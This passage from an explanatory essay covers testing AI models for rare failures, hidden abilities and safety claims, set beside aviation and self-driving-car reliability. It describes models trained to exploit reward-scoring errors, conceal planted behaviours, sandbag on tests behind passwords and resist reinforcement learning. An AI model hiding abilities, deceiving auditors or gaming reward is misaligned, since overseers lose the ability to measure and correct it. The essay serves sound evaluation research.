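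Finding one failure took far fewer runs than estimating the failure rate. Uesato and colleagues also used the predictor for importance sampling, choosing starting conditions in proportion to the square root of their predicted risk. A posture with a 1% chance of a fall would come up ten times as often as an equally common posture with a 0.01% chance. Estimating the humanoid's failure rate within a factor of three, with 95% confidence, took 15,000 runs with this method and 510,000 with random testing. The search needed only about 33 runs to find a fall because it could stop at the first weakness, while a rate estimate has to cover all of them.

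They argue that the estimates would have varied widely if the method had neglected any kind of failure. But as the ledger example showed, neglecting one can also produce estimates that are all stable and too low. The estimates' agreement with a reference rate from 20 million ordinary runs is stronger evidence that the method neglected none, though few testers of a deployed system could carry out that many runs.

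A similar method exists for language models. *predicting rare llm failures with 30 fewer rollouts* blends a model with a related version in which the failure is common, and measures the failure rate at several blends. The logarithm of the rate falls roughly in a straight line as the original model's share of the blend increases. If the rate were 10%, 1% and 0.1% when the original model made up 40%, 60% and 80% of the blend, the line would predict 0.01% for the original alone. The prediction will be wrong if the trend stops being linear beyond the measured blends.

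### Planted behaviours

Researchers have measured detection in language models by training a behaviour into a model and asking investigators to find it. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an early exercise. The researchers taught a model about errors in the systems that score AI outputs during training, then trained it to exploit some of those errors. The model also exploited errors that its training had not rewarded. Teams of researchers then investigated it without being told its objective.

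Three of the four teams found the planted objective. This result gives a 95% lower bound of only 25% on the detection probability d, and the bound applies only to that objective in that model. All four teams might have missed a different objective.

Bricken and colleagues (2025) made the exercise repeatable by replacing the human teams with AI agents. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) extended this approach to a varied set of 56 models. They trained each model to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and not to admit to it. Their investigator, an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, was told that each model had a planted behaviour. In each run, it wrote up to about 25,000 tokens and then made ten guesses. A run succeeded if any guess was right. They ran the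 investigator 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool, which used another model to generate varied prompts, raised this to 58%. Tools that examine the model's internal activity helped with some models but were less effective overall. The next table treats the observed success rates as exact values of d and shows how many independent failed runs are needed to bring the chance of a miss to 5% or less. Petri is an automated auditing program whose results the investigator could read.

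| Planted behaviour | Tools | Successful runs | Failed runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting animal welfare by withholding information | Chat | 60 of 64 | 2 |
| Protecting animal welfare by withholding information | Chat and Petri | 37 of 64 | 4 |
| Deferring to users who are wrong | Chat | 17 of 64 | 10 |
| Deferring to users who are wrong | Chat and Petri | 41 of 64 | 3 |
| Scepticism about AI regulation (one model) | Chat | 1 of 16 | 47 |
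| Scepticism about AI regulation (same model) | Chat and generated prompts | 15 of 16 | 2 |

An average d can therefore be badly misleading. If d were 35.5% for every behaviour, seven runs would miss a behaviour less than 5% of the time. But suppose d is 70% for half of all behaviours and 1% for the other half. The average is still 35.5%, yet seven runs would miss a randomly chosen behaviour 47% of the time. The first few failures mostly rule out the behaviours that are easy to find, and further failures add little. A tester should report d separately for each kind of control and give most attention to the kinds the search finds least often.

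The investigator's success also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged over all tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had been trained more strongly not to confess. In that group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

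Sometimes the investigator had the evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One model became more and more enthusiastic as conversations went on, and Petri's summaries described this directly, but the investigator took it for flattery. A measurement of d therefore has to cover the whole investigation, including the final interpretation.

Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviours produced by narrow training may be easier to find than ones that emerge by themselves, in which case d would be too high for real audits. Knowing that there was something to find must also have helped the investigator. But the investigator ran on one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a stronger investigator with more time would probably find more.

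### Searches that find patterns that aren't there

AuditBench's scoring did not penalise nine wrong guesses, so its success rates estimate q1 without a matching estimate of q0. False findings are a serious problem for automated searches. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested several methods in which a model proposes patterns in another model's behaviour. Depending on the method, 40% to 95% of the reported patterns were false on average.

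Madras and colleagues distinguish an example of a failure from a pattern of failure. If the file agent deletes a ledger from a folder with Arabic file names, that one run shows it can make this mistake, but more runs are needed to show that it often mishandles such folders. In their first remedy, they use half of the budget to propose patterns and the other half to test them on new outputs. Each pattern gets a score like the betting scores in sequential tests. With 20 candidates and a permitted false discovery rate of 10%, a single reported pattern needs a score of at least 200, while ten reported together need at least 20 each.

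This brought false discoveries down to about the permitted rate, but the methods found 36% fewer true patterns on average. The tester also had to set the maximum number of candidates in advance. Allowing for 100 candidates but testing only 20 makes the required scores five times too high. The new method, DISCO, avoids this by using the number of candidates actually tested, and it recovered some of the lost discoveries.

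A search also tends to find outputs that the judge misclassifies. Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026), in *WeirdChat*, searched six open-weight models for strange or harmful replies to a single message. Their first judge for encouragement of self-harm counted advice to apply ice to the skin as encouragement, and the search found replies giving that advice. They had people review what the search found and revised the judge's instructions until its verdicts matched the reviewers'. A judge that is accurate on ordinary outputs can still fail in a search, because the search concentrates on the outputs that the judge gets wrong.

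### Lower bounds on a behaviour's frequency

When an event is very rare, a search program gets no signal about which prompts are more promising. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, addressed this in 2025 with the propensity bound, which its summary on 3Blue1Brown's recruitment page, *3b1b Talent*, describes as a lower limit on how often and how strongly a model's responses meet a written description. Transluce trained agents to write realistic prompts that raise this limit, and tested them on Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models. The agents found previously unknown behaviours, including encouraging self-harm in reply to ordinary-seeming prompts.

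Schwettmann (2025), in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, explains that the bound uses samples from a separate proposal model, as importance sampling does. A standard lower bound from such samples is the geometric mean of the weights, which can never exceed their ordinary mean. Suppose a proposal always deletes the ledger, using one of two commands equally often. The original agent writes the first command in 1 run in 100,000 and the second in 1 run in 10 million. Each weight is the agent's probability of writing a command divided by the proposal's, so the weights are 0.00002 and 0.0000002. Their ordinary mean is the true rate, about 1 in 100,000. Their geometric mean is 1 in 500,000, which is a lower bound but only about a fifth of the true rate.

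A lower bound of this kind can show that a prompt is dangerous before the original model has produced the event, but it cannot show that a prompt is safe. A very low bound may mean that the event is rare, or only that the proposal produces it in ways the original model seldom would.

### Too rare to matter, or outside the search

Critics of adversarial search object that its successes may have little to do with ordinary use. Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, point out that optimising prompts often produces strings that real users are unlikely to type. Schwettmann concedes that Transluce's methods find situations that elicit a behaviour but do not measure how likely those situations are. Anthropic advises caution even about the frequencies it measures within scenarios from its own searches, because it was looking for failures and tailored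 many details to particular models. A lower rate in another model may only mean that nobody found the version of the scenario that would affect it most.

Some searches cover only inputs that matter in practice. Uesato and colleagues allowed only starting conditions from the ordinary distribution. Adaptive stress testing, developed for aircraft collision-avoidance systems, looks for the most probable sequence of events that ends in failure. Rahn and colleagues search for whole categories of user requests instead of single strings. Chowdhury and colleagues grouped their successful prompts into more than 1,300 patterns, resampled the replies, and found success rates ranging from 1% of responses to nearly all of them. These rates apply only once such a prompt has been sent, so a tester still needs to know how often people send them.

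How much an unlikely input matters also depends on who chooses the inputs. If one folder in a billion triggers the behaviour in the file agent, an office will probably never encounter it by chance. But an attacker who knows about that folder can create it on purpose, however rare it is in ordinary use.

Conversely, a search can miss common behaviours that lie outside its scope. A long search for sabotage might not reveal that a model flatters everyone, though a few dozen ordinary conversations would. Petri's default scenarios mostly involve high-stakes opportunities for sabotage. In AuditBench, investigators who read Petri's results did slightly worse overall than those with chat alone (30.9% against 35.5%). They questioned the target model about a third as often, and in half of these runs they used their questions to test ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation.

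Uesato and colleagues suggest running random testing and the learned method side by side. The tester uses the estimate from random testing if it produces several failures, and the learned method's estimate otherwise. Running both takes at most twice as much effort as random testing alone.

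## Does failing to act show a lack of ability?

Sampling and adversarial search both test a model in a particular set-up, with a given set of tools, budget and amount of help, so the success rate depends on the set-up as well as the model. If the set-up is too weak for the task, more trials only tighten the bound on the success rate in that set-up, which doesn't justify claiming that the model is unable to do the task.

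In an invented example, a tester asks an agent to break into a practice server, allowing 100,000 tokens per attempt and no debugger (a tool for examining a program as it runs). The agent fails all 3,000 attempts, so the 95% upper bound on its success rate is 0.1%. A second tester gives the same model a debugger and 10 million tokens per attempt, and it succeeds 30% of the time. Both results are correct for the conditions tested. Running 300,000 short attempts could lower the first bound to 0.001%, even further from 30%. Nine long attempts would have a 96% chance of including a success and would use less than a third of the tokens allowed for the 3,000 short ones.

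*How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) gave 11 models the same prompt with a limit of 1,500 output tokens and then with a limit of 8,000. Eight models ran out of tokens at the lower limit and gave invalid answers, but all eight gave valid answers at the higher limit. Repeating the test at 1,500 tokens would mostly have produced more unfinished answers.

### Prompts, attempts, scaffolding and help

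Paraphrasing a request can make a model far more likely to answer it, and prompts also affect scores on ordinary tests of skill. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tried worked examples and sixteen system prompts on several models. Even unrelated prompts sometimes raised scores, and the prompts that helped varied between models. A tester therefore cannot assume that the best prompt for one model is the best for another.

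Many models also have a setting for how much they reason before acting. *Claw-Eval* (2026) compared low, medium and high settings on 161 agent tasks, counting a task as passed only if the model succeeded in all three attempts. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 32.3% of tasks at the low setting and 55.9% at the high one. GPT-5.4's pass rate varied by no more than 3.7 percentage points across the three settings and was highest at medium.

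Besides making several separate attempts, a model can revise its answer within a single run. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, studied this on five benchmarks in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). The study ran six models five times per task under each of two conditions and let them submit up to 999 answers in each run. Revision raised the share of tasks solved above what the first answer alone achieved, with gains ranging from 6.4 percentage points on the research-level mathematics problems of FrontierMath to 17.3 on the expert questions of Humanity's Last Exam. These figures count a run as successful if any of its answers was right, so a user who cannot recognise the right answer would gain less.

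Scaffolding, the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its memory, can have an even larger effect. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports a case from ARC, a family of reasoning tests. The official scaffolding discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and eventually removed its older actions from view. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the older actions raised the score from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as many tokens.

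Human help is harder to standardise. McFadyen and colleagues tested a simple form by telling the models, in half of the runs, whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, revising answers added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. On FrontierMath and two other benchmarks, the feedback made no statistically significant difference. A real helper could do much more, such as supplying missing facts or carrying out physical steps. Uplift studies measure the effect of such help by comparing what people achieve with and without a model. The *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), an agenda with more than 100 contributors, lists these studies among the research priorities for biological and chemical security.

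### Larger token budgets

A token budget limits how much text a model may read and write in one run. McFadyen and colleagues raised these budgets well above usual levels and had the model summarise its earlier work when its memory filled up.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
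| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The first two gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The gains on the software benchmarks were small partly because the usual budgets were already large. By contrast, a budget more than 600 times as large produced almost no gain on HealthBench.

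Cybersecurity has produced some of the clearest gains. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports tests, run with the security company Irregular, that gave models 10 to 50 times the usual token budgets. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A run at the higher limit cost about $10 on average and at most $60, so it did not require a government's resources. Success rose by roughly the same amount each time the budget doubled, so each further gain requires twice as many additional tokens as the last.

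AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes a simulated attack on a computer network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. A tester who tried budgets of 1, 5 and 20 million tokens would have seen no completions and might have concluded that a larger budget would not help. AISI scores the test by 32 milestones, and partial progress through them gives an earlier warning that a model might complete the attack with more tokens.

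Across AISI's cybersecurity tasks and a set of software tasks from the evaluation organisation METR, the number of tokens an agent needs is roughly proportional to the time a skilled person takes. AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week's work. A thousand failed attempts at a week-long task, each limited to a million tokens, are therefore almost no evidence that the agent can't do it. However, the relationship is loose, and AISI has tested it only in these two fields.

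Giving an agent more tokens doesn't always help. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found that substantially more tokens made a negligible difference to one model on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) reran 21 attempts without the 5-million-token limit that had stopped them. Some improved substantially, but the agents generally still fell short. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and least when feedback is weak.

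A tester can therefore plot success against budget and see whether the curve has flattened. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, the score is a lower bound on what the model can do. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets", at which a model no longer solves harder tasks as its budget grows. But McFadyen and colleagues caution that a curve may also flatten because of a time limit or poor memory management, in which case different scaffolding could make it rise again.

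### Negative findings that did not last

In 2023, Tom Davidson and colleagues reviewed ways to improve a finished model, including prompting methods, tools, scaffolding and choosing the best of several answers. They measured each improvement by the increase in training computation that would have had the same effect. For most, that increase was more than fivefold, and for some it was more than twentyfold. Fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, so many people besides the developer could afford such improvements.

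Meta's benchmark CyberSecEval 2 had reported that language models were poor at exploiting software flaws, with a top score of 0.05 out of 1 on its buffer overflow tests. In June 2024, Google's security research team, Project Zero, retested this finding in Project Naptime. The team gave models a debugger, a code browser, a way to run Python scripts, room to reason at length and repeated attempts. The top score rose to 1.00 on the buffer overflow tests and from 0.24 to 0.76 on a harder group. The original scores were a fair record of the original set-up, but they were weak evidence of what an attacker with ordinary tools could achieve.

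Project Naptime grew into Big Sleep, a collaboration with Google DeepMind. In November 2024, Big Sleep reported a previously unknown, exploitable flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. The developers fixed the flaw before it reached an official release. By 2026, according to McFadyen and colleagues, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks.

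Naptime overturned a finding by changing the set-up, but other findings become outdated when new models are released. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 464* that the best success rate on the Remote Labor Index, a test built from online freelance projects, rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that, within six months, the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty.

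### Models that hold back

A model may also fail because it is not using an ability it has, which researchers call sandbagging. A model might do this strategically, for instance because it recognises that it is being tested. Taylor and colleagues add that training can accidentally cause underperformance, such as when a developer tries to remove a dangerous skill but only hides it, and that a malicious developer could deliberately train a model to underperform.

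Repeated sampling cannot distinguish a model that lacks an ability from one that hides it perfectly. Suppose one model cannot do a task, and another can but answers exactly as the first would whenever it is tested. Both have the same chance of failing n times in a row, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1 for every n. If a tester initially assigns a 10% probability to hidden ability and 90% to true inability, those probabilities stay the same even after 3 million failures.

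Taylor and colleagues tested how well investigators can tell deliberate underperformance from a lack of ability. One team prepared five models, two of which it had trained to underperform on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were honest but had odd habits or features meant to arouse suspicion. A second team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five correctly. It missed one of the underperforming models, which had learned to imitate the answers of a real, weaker model, so its mistakes looked natural. It also wrongly classified all three honest models as deliberately underperforming, including a copy of a small public model to which the first team had added layers that did nothing.

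### What fine-tuning can and cannot establish

Fine-tuning on the task itself can reveal abilities that prompting does not. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well when a password was present and to imitate a much weaker model when it was absent. They then tried to recover the good performance without the password. The locked models served as positive controls for elicitation because the researchers knew the models had the ability.

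On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, training on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the performance that Greenblatt and colleagues had hidden. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations, probably because each answer contains so little information. Training on one subject could also recover hidden performance on others.

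When the demonstrations came from a weaker model, the locked models improved but often stayed far below their true level, however many demonstrations were used. Greenblatt and colleagues concluded that this weakened the evidence from tests in which Anthropic had fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. The problem is worst, and matters most, for skills that exceed human ability, because nobody can write good demonstrations of them.

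When there are no good demonstrations, a tester can use reinforcement learning, which lets the model make many attempts and rewards the successful ones. This recovered most of the hidden performance on some tasks but did poorly in mathematics, where the locked models rarely produced a correct solution. One of the methods generated 640 attempts in each of 50 rounds, or 32,000 attempts. If a model's initial success rate were 1 in 100,000 and did not change, the chance of getting at least one success to reward would be only 27%. A model might also deliberately avoid succeeding. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models that resisted reinforcement learning on selected tasks while performing normally on related ones.

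In the exercise by Taylor and colleagues, training on one demonstration worked on both underperforming models, although the investigators ran out of time to try it on one of them and that result came later. With two successes in two attempts, we can conclude only that the method works at least 22% of the time, at 95% confidence. Both research teams also warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that hide an ability for other reasons. In a small experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards.

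A success after fine-tuning is ambiguous because the training may have taught the skill. Training on one demonstration raised the scores of two honest models by 10 points on some tests. It raised an underperforming model's score by about 35 points on a hacking test where supplying the password added only 13, so much of the gain was probably not hidden ability. In tic-tac-toe, most models reached nearly 100% after seeing one winning game, but their opponent always made the same replies, so they only had to repeat the moves.

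A tester who wants to know whether a model was hiding a skill has to separate skill that fine-tuning revealed from skill that it taught. This distinction doesn't matter if the tester wants to know what someone could do with a copy of the model, because both count. Continued failure after fine-tuning is good evidence of inability if the same training has worked on convincing controls, but it doesn't rule out success with better tools, larger training runs or demonstrations that nobody has yet produced.

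### Why an inability finding needs a date

In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI published a negative result that is closely tied to the conditions of the test. Epoch tested whether models could invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they had not seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). In that method, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of GPU time, a strong existing method to beat, and no internet access. Sol's best method achieved 15% of the human method's gain after adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5's achieved no real improvement.

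This supports a claim about two named models, one research problem and a budget worth thousands of dollars. It is stronger evidence than a single failed prompt because the models had time to run experiments and adjust their approach. Epoch also found that Fable 5 fell short when given the paper, which suggests that the difficulty lay in carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them. But neither result shows what the models would do with ten times the budget or a human adviser.

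Newer models came out before Epoch finished its write-up, but they could not take the same test because their training data probably included the paper. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the published method. A fair repeat therefore requires a different discovery that is unpublished or very recent. Epoch plans to expand and repeat the test, and AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* announces plans to repeat a related study regularly as training and scaffolding improve.

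Between repeated tests, evaluators can keep a safety margin by treating a result as a warning before it reaches a dangerous level. In its first Frontier Safety Framework (2024), Google DeepMind aimed to retest models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress, with warning tests set early enough to leave a buffer. Some thresholds include a forecast. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) paraphrases one threshold in Anthropic's policy as applying when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate previously sustained.

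The size of a margin depends on how fast models are expected to improve. One common measure of ability is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes with a given reliability. AISI estimated that the horizon for cyber tasks was doubling every 8 months as of November 2025 and every 4.7 months as of February 2026, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. Suppose a developer sets a limit of 40 hours and will not test again for six months. For models to stay under the limit until then, today's best must have a horizon below about 24 hours if horizons double every 8 months, or below about 17 hours if they double every 4.7 months. Two later models substantially exceeded both trends, so even the larger margin might be too small.

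An error in the token budget can use up the whole margin. AISI estimates that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increases the best current models' horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. That sevenfold increase equals about 13 months of progress at one doubling every 4.7 months. A developer who tested only at the lower budget would think the 40-hour limit was twenty times the current horizon, when it was less than three times.

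These trends describe successive models. For a single released model with fixed parameters, the margin has to cover only better elicitation and cheaper computing. It may still need to be large, as the near tripling of GPT-5.6 Sol's ARC score showed. A finding about one model also may not hold for the next. AISI reports that newer models do better on average but do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite.

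### Can anyone refute "you didn't try hard enough"?

If every failure might be due to weak elicitation, no test can establish inability. Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and count only reasonable prompts, excluding those that supply the skill themselves, such as a translation request that includes a dictionary. Without such a limit, a developer could never disprove a claim that its model has a hidden ability. A tester with unlimited fine-tuning could also teach a model almost anything and then declare that the original was dangerous.

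The usual reply is to limit the claim to a named actor with stated resources. McFadyen and colleagues note that results at large budgets show what well-resourced groups could do, while results at small budgets show what people with little money could do. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers also calls for elicitation that matches the capabilities of likely misusers. A single success refutes such a claim if it falls within the stated limits, but not if it takes a hundred times the resources.

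As a hypothetical example, suppose the claim is that an amateur with $1,000 has less than a 5% chance of getting an agent to complete a certain attack. At $10 per run, the amateur can afford 100 runs. To support the claim with 95% confidence, a tester needs about 58.4 times as many runs (ln 0.05 / ln 0.95) in the same set-up, with the agent never completing the attack. That is about 5,840 runs, costing $58,400, which a large developer can easily afford.

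The harder part is that testers have to be at least as good at elicitation as the actor, and they should assume that even an amateur can download scaffolding written by experts. If the model's parameters are public, the actor can also fine-tune it, so Bengio and colleagues call for tests of deliberate harmful retraining before release. Testers can at least report how hard they tried, but many do not. The Future of Life Institute compared eight companies' reports on models from 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described measures such as tools, custom training and repeated attempts, while the other five companies mentioned no elicitation methods.

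The actor's resources also change after the test. If the price of computing halves, the amateur can buy 200 runs with $1,000 instead of 100, and the same 5,840 clean runs then support only the claim that the chance of success is below about 10%.

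## What do safety engineers do when testing cannot reach the required rate?

Tests can show that an event happens in fewer than 1 run in 10,000, but they can rarely show that it happens less than once in a billion hours. Engineers who build aircraft and nuclear plants encountered this limit decades ago. They combine tests with other evidence and, where they can, design the system so that the failure cannot happen.

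### A billion hours without a failure

The most quoted requirement in civil aviation is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider this reasonable because a system that just meets it still has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure across a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

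By the zero-failure bound, demonstrating that rate at 95% confidence takes about 3 billion hours without a failure, or 342,000 years for a single copy of the system. Also in 1993, Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a stricter target in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this target fails once in 10 billion hours on average. The middle column gives their figures, and the last column adds the length of a failure-free test.

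| Copies on test | Average wait for the first failure | Clean test for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years | 3.4 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years | 342,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years | 34,200 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years | 342 years |

The problem remains in a Bayesian calculation. Littlewood and Strigini find, in agreement with Laplace's rule, that without prior knowledge a system must run for a billion hours without a failure before an assessor can give it an even chance of running for a billion more. An assessor who can test for only 1,000 hours but wants an even chance of a million failure-free hours must essentially believe the system will achieve this before the test begins.

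Fixing each fault as it appears does not help enough either, because the most frequent faults appear first and the rest take longer and longer to find. In Littlewood and Strigini's data on a command and control system, the ratio of total testing time to the estimated average time to the next failure rose from 22 after 40 failures to 70 after 130. Butler and Finelli extended the trend for one program and found that reaching their target would take 23 fixes, and that finding the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and only another long run without failures would give confidence that it had not.

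Some engineers hoped to reach very low failure rates by having separate teams write versions of the same program and using the output that most versions agree on. This works well if the versions fail independently, but experiments found a much smaller improvement than independence would imply. One reason is that some inputs are hard for every team. Suppose 1% of inputs are difficult, and each of two programs fails on a random 10% of those and on nothing else. Each program fails on 1 input in 1,000, so if the failures were independent, both would fail on 1 in a million. But both actually fail on 1 in 10,000, a hundred times as often. An AI agent and the model that monitors it could share a weakness in the same way, for example if both misread the same kind of folder.

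Unlike aircraft engineers, AI developers can run many copies of a system quickly. Butler and Finelli recognized that test speed matters. If a system receives one input a day and testing that input takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure at their target failure rate drops from over a million years to 1.3 years. An agent that runs once a day would need about 1.25 billion clean runs to meet the same target at 95% confidence. At $1 a run, that costs $1.25 billion, so the limit becomes money instead of time.

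In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, their 2011 review of the debate, Littlewood and Strigini accept that cheaper computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. Other doubts, such as whether the simulation and the judge are trustworthy, then become more important. They also correct readers who credit them with a fixed limit, such as 1 failure in 10,000 demands. The limit depends on the system, the available evidence and how much testing someone can afford.

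### Driving 275 million miles

The best-known calculation of this kind concerns self-driving cars. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, treat each mile as a trial and a death as the event. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show at 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, the cars must drive

ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) = 275 million miles

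without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years.

Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by then without a death. That sets an upper bound of about 230 deaths per 100 million miles, more than 200 times the human rate. Injuries are more common than deaths, with human drivers reporting 77 per 100 million miles, so about 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars' injury rate is no higher. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take far more driving than bounding it. If the cars were as safe as human drivers, it would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

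A larger fleet would finish sooner, and 10,000 cars could drive the 275 million miles in about six and a half weeks. But if the cars were only as safe as human drivers, those miles would include three deaths on average. Testing on public roads exposes people to the danger being measured, whereas a developer can let the file agent destroy any number of simulated ledgers without hurting anyone. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers need other ways to demonstrate safety, and that some uncertainty will remain even then.

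### What prior evidence can save

One such way is to count evidence from before the road test. But assessors who choose a prior for convenience may assume much more than anyone knows, as in the contrast agent example. In conservative Bayesian inference, assessors state only the few beliefs they can justify, then use the least favourable prior that fits those beliefs.

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, consider an expert who makes a single claim about a system's probability of failure. Suppose the expert is 99% sure that the system fails less than once in a billion uses. In the worst case, the remaining 1% is the probability that the system always fails. The claim then guarantees only that the chance of failure at the next use is at most about 1%, which is ten million times the claimed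 rate.

Road tests can improve on this, because testing would soon expose a car that often kills people. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) applies the method to Kalra and Paddock's problem. The assessor states a goal, for example that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers, and how confident they are that the cars already meet it. In the worst case for a clean test, cars that meet the goal only just meet it, and all the others are slightly worse than human drivers, which makes them the hardest bad cars to detect.

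Let p be the rate to rule out, g the goal and θ the prior confidence that the true rate is at or below g. For small rates, the number of clean miles needed for 95% posterior confidence is approximately

ln[19 × (1 − θ)/θ] / (p − g),

where 19 is the odds that correspond to 95%. Zhao and colleagues report the results for 10% and 90%, and the formula supplies the others.

| Prior confidence that the cars are 100 times safer than people | Clean miles needed |
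|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

An assessor who is 90% confident before testing that the car meets the required rate saves three-quarters of the 275 million miles, while one who is 50% confident saves almost nothing. An assessor who starts at 95% already has the required confidence and needs no test driving. The safety claim therefore depends mostly on how well the assessor can justify that prior confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simple safety systems without machine learning, such as one that stops the car, which engineers can verify by ordinary methods. They admit that nobody has yet worked out how to justify prior beliefs strong enough for the safety levels people want from such cars.

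The same formula works for the file agent. A developer who is 90% confident before testing that the true rate is at most 1 in a million needs about 7,550 clean runs, instead of 29,956, to show that the agent removes the ledger in fewer than 1 run in 10,000. No number of clean runs can support a claim below 1 in a million, because the developer has stated no belief about lower rates.

Conservative assumptions greatly increase the testing required once an event occurs. Suppose the cars have caused one death and the developer wants to claim fewer than 4.12 deaths per billion miles. A uniform prior requires 1.15 billion miles in total, and the conservative method, starting from 90% confidence, requires 3.88 billion. After the death, the least favourable prior is one in which the good cars cause only one death in a thousand trillion miles, the lowest rate that Zhao and colleagues consider possible.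 Cars that safe would almost never cause a death, so the death is strong evidence that these are not the good cars.

### "Extremely improbable"

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's rules for large aeroplanes, known as CS-25, require any catastrophic failure condition to be "extremely improbable" and not to result from a single failure. Under the agency's guidance, an extremely improbable condition is one that is not expected to occur during the whole operating life of all aeroplanes of one type, and whose average probability per flight hour is of the order of one in a billion or less. The US Federal Aviation Administration uses the same phrase and the same number.

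The one-in-a-billion figure comes from a rough calculation about past accidents. Serious accidents from operational and airframe causes happened about once per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. The regulators assumed about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions per aircraft, so each condition's share was one in a billion per flight hour. For milder outcomes, the guidance says a "hazardous" failure condition must be "extremely remote", at most about one in 10 million flight hours, and a "major" one must be "remote", at most about one in 100,000.

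Aircraft engineers measure how often components fail and use those rates to calculate how often dangerous combinations would occur, rather than testing an aircraft for a billion hours. If each of two pumps fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour once in 10 billion hours. This result depends heavily on the failures being independent. If one pump failure in 1,000 has a cause that disables both pumps, such as dirty fuel, the rate rises to about one in 100 million hours, ten times the permitted level. The ban on catastrophic single failures applies whatever the calculated probability, so it gives some protection if the calculation is wrong.

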